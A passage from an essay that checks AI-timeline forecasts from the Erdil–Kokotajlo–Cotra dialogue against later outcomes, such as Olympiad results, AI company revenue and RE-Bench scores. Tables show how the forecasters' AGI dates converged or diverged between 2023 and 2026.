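| Erdil: AI in 2033 still has strange gaps and weak research judgment | True of models in 2026 | Too early to score |
| Kokotajlo's scenario: superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026 | It didn't happen | A thought experiment |

Cotra described her expectations in early 2025, when she already knew how events had turned out, so her account is weaker evidence than what Erdil wrote at the time.

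Both debaters were too cautious about AI capabilities. Erdil predicted that the Olympiad milestone would take five years, three times as long as it did. He was at least as far off on revenue, because $17 billion a quarter is an annual rate of $68 billion, more than twice what he expected after ten years. Simply extrapolating revenue growth would have been more accurate. Greenblatt noted in early 2025 that AI companies' revenue was tripling each year, which implied $30 billion in 2026.

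Forecasters underestimated AI's revenue as well as its capabilities, so they did not overestimate its economic effects in general. Cotra did overestimate how soon people other than programmers would find agents useful. Both errors were possible because revenue can grow very quickly if one profession pays a great deal for a product that few others need. In 2026, readers of the dialogue still disagreed about how much more useful agents had become to non-programmers.

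Revenue on this scale is also weak evidence for or against Erdil's main economic forecast, that AI in 2033 would be valuable without transforming the economy. Anthropic's $68 billion is only about 0.2% of American output.

Kokotajlo did better on a question that nobody scored at the time. One of the other two told him that doubling the speed of AI research would be at least as big a change as raising AI's revenue from $100 billion a year to $10 trillion. Kokotajlo thought the doubling would be easy because many simple improvements remained. If METR is right, AI had brought one company most of the way to that doubling while its revenue was still below $100 billion a year.

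The absence of superintelligence doesn't prove him wrong, since his median forecast was a year later than the scenario. In early 2025 he also predicted, more specifically, that by the end of the year AI would do extremely well on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and write papers that were often buggy and nearly always unimportant. He expected AI to do such research reliably about two years after that. The best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was only slightly above that of human experts. The second part of his prediction still looks plausible, as expert reviewers were clearly rejecting AI-written papers in November 2026, but the full prediction can't be tested until the end of 2027.

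### Whether the gap narrowed

How the debaters' forecasts changed depends on the measure. The dates used earlier for Vera and Tom, the imaginary forecasters who illustrated the measures, are the ones Erdil and Kokotajlo actually gave in 2023 and early 2025. The later figures extend Erdil and Kokotajlo's record.

| | Gap between their dates | Years each expected to wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
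| November 2023 | 36 years | 4 and 40 | 10 |
| Early 2025 | 28 years | 2 and 30 | 15 |
| Late 2025 | 15 years | 5 and 20 | 4 |
| November 2026, if Erdil still says 2045 | 18 years | 1 and 19 | 19 |

The gap in years between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's dates halved, almost entirely because Erdil's moved 18 years earlier. Kokotajlo's moved later and then returned to where it began. As a ratio, the gap fell from 15 to 4 during 2025 and then rose to 19. The last row is uncertain because Erdil has not given a new date. He wrote in 2026 that he didn't believe there was a 30% chance of superintelligent AGI within a few years, which is consistent with a median well before 2045.

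Cotra's forecast at first moved closer to Kokotajlo's. By early 2025, the gap between their dates had fallen from nine years to about four, and the ratio of the years left until her date to the years left until his had fallen from 3.3 to about 3. She has not published a date to compare with his latest one.

Like Tom, Kokotajlo has changed his mind, even though his forecast has returned to 2027. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, and in November 2026, with three of the four years gone, his team gave a 35–65% chance of something very similar.

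This comparison relies on three people's own accounts of what influenced them, and people often misremember why they changed their minds. None of the three said that an argument from the dialogue had changed their forecast. Erdil cited revenue, Cotra cited test results, and Kokotajlo's team cited METR. Their evidence also overlaps, since by early 2025 Cotra was deferring heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR, which she has since joined.

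Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she wasn't sure why people who disagree about AI and economic growth don't converge, but noticed that each side can explain away the other's case. People who expect slow change remember that revolutions have always been predicted. Those who expect fast change think their critics assume there must be a bottleneck, and find that each one they examine would slow growth but still leave it well above 2% a year. This may also help explain why Erdil could be wrong about both mathematics and revenue and still expect a 20-year wait.

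Nobody knows what the three would have forecast if they had never debated. The closest comparison is with Greenblatt, who read the dialogue but didn't take part. He started with timelines a little shorter than Cotra's, and by early 2025 both had moved to nearly the same date. His reasons were faster progress on tests and OpenAI's o3. But Cotra was partly relying on his judgment by then, so comparing them can't separate the effect of taking part from that of seeing the same results.
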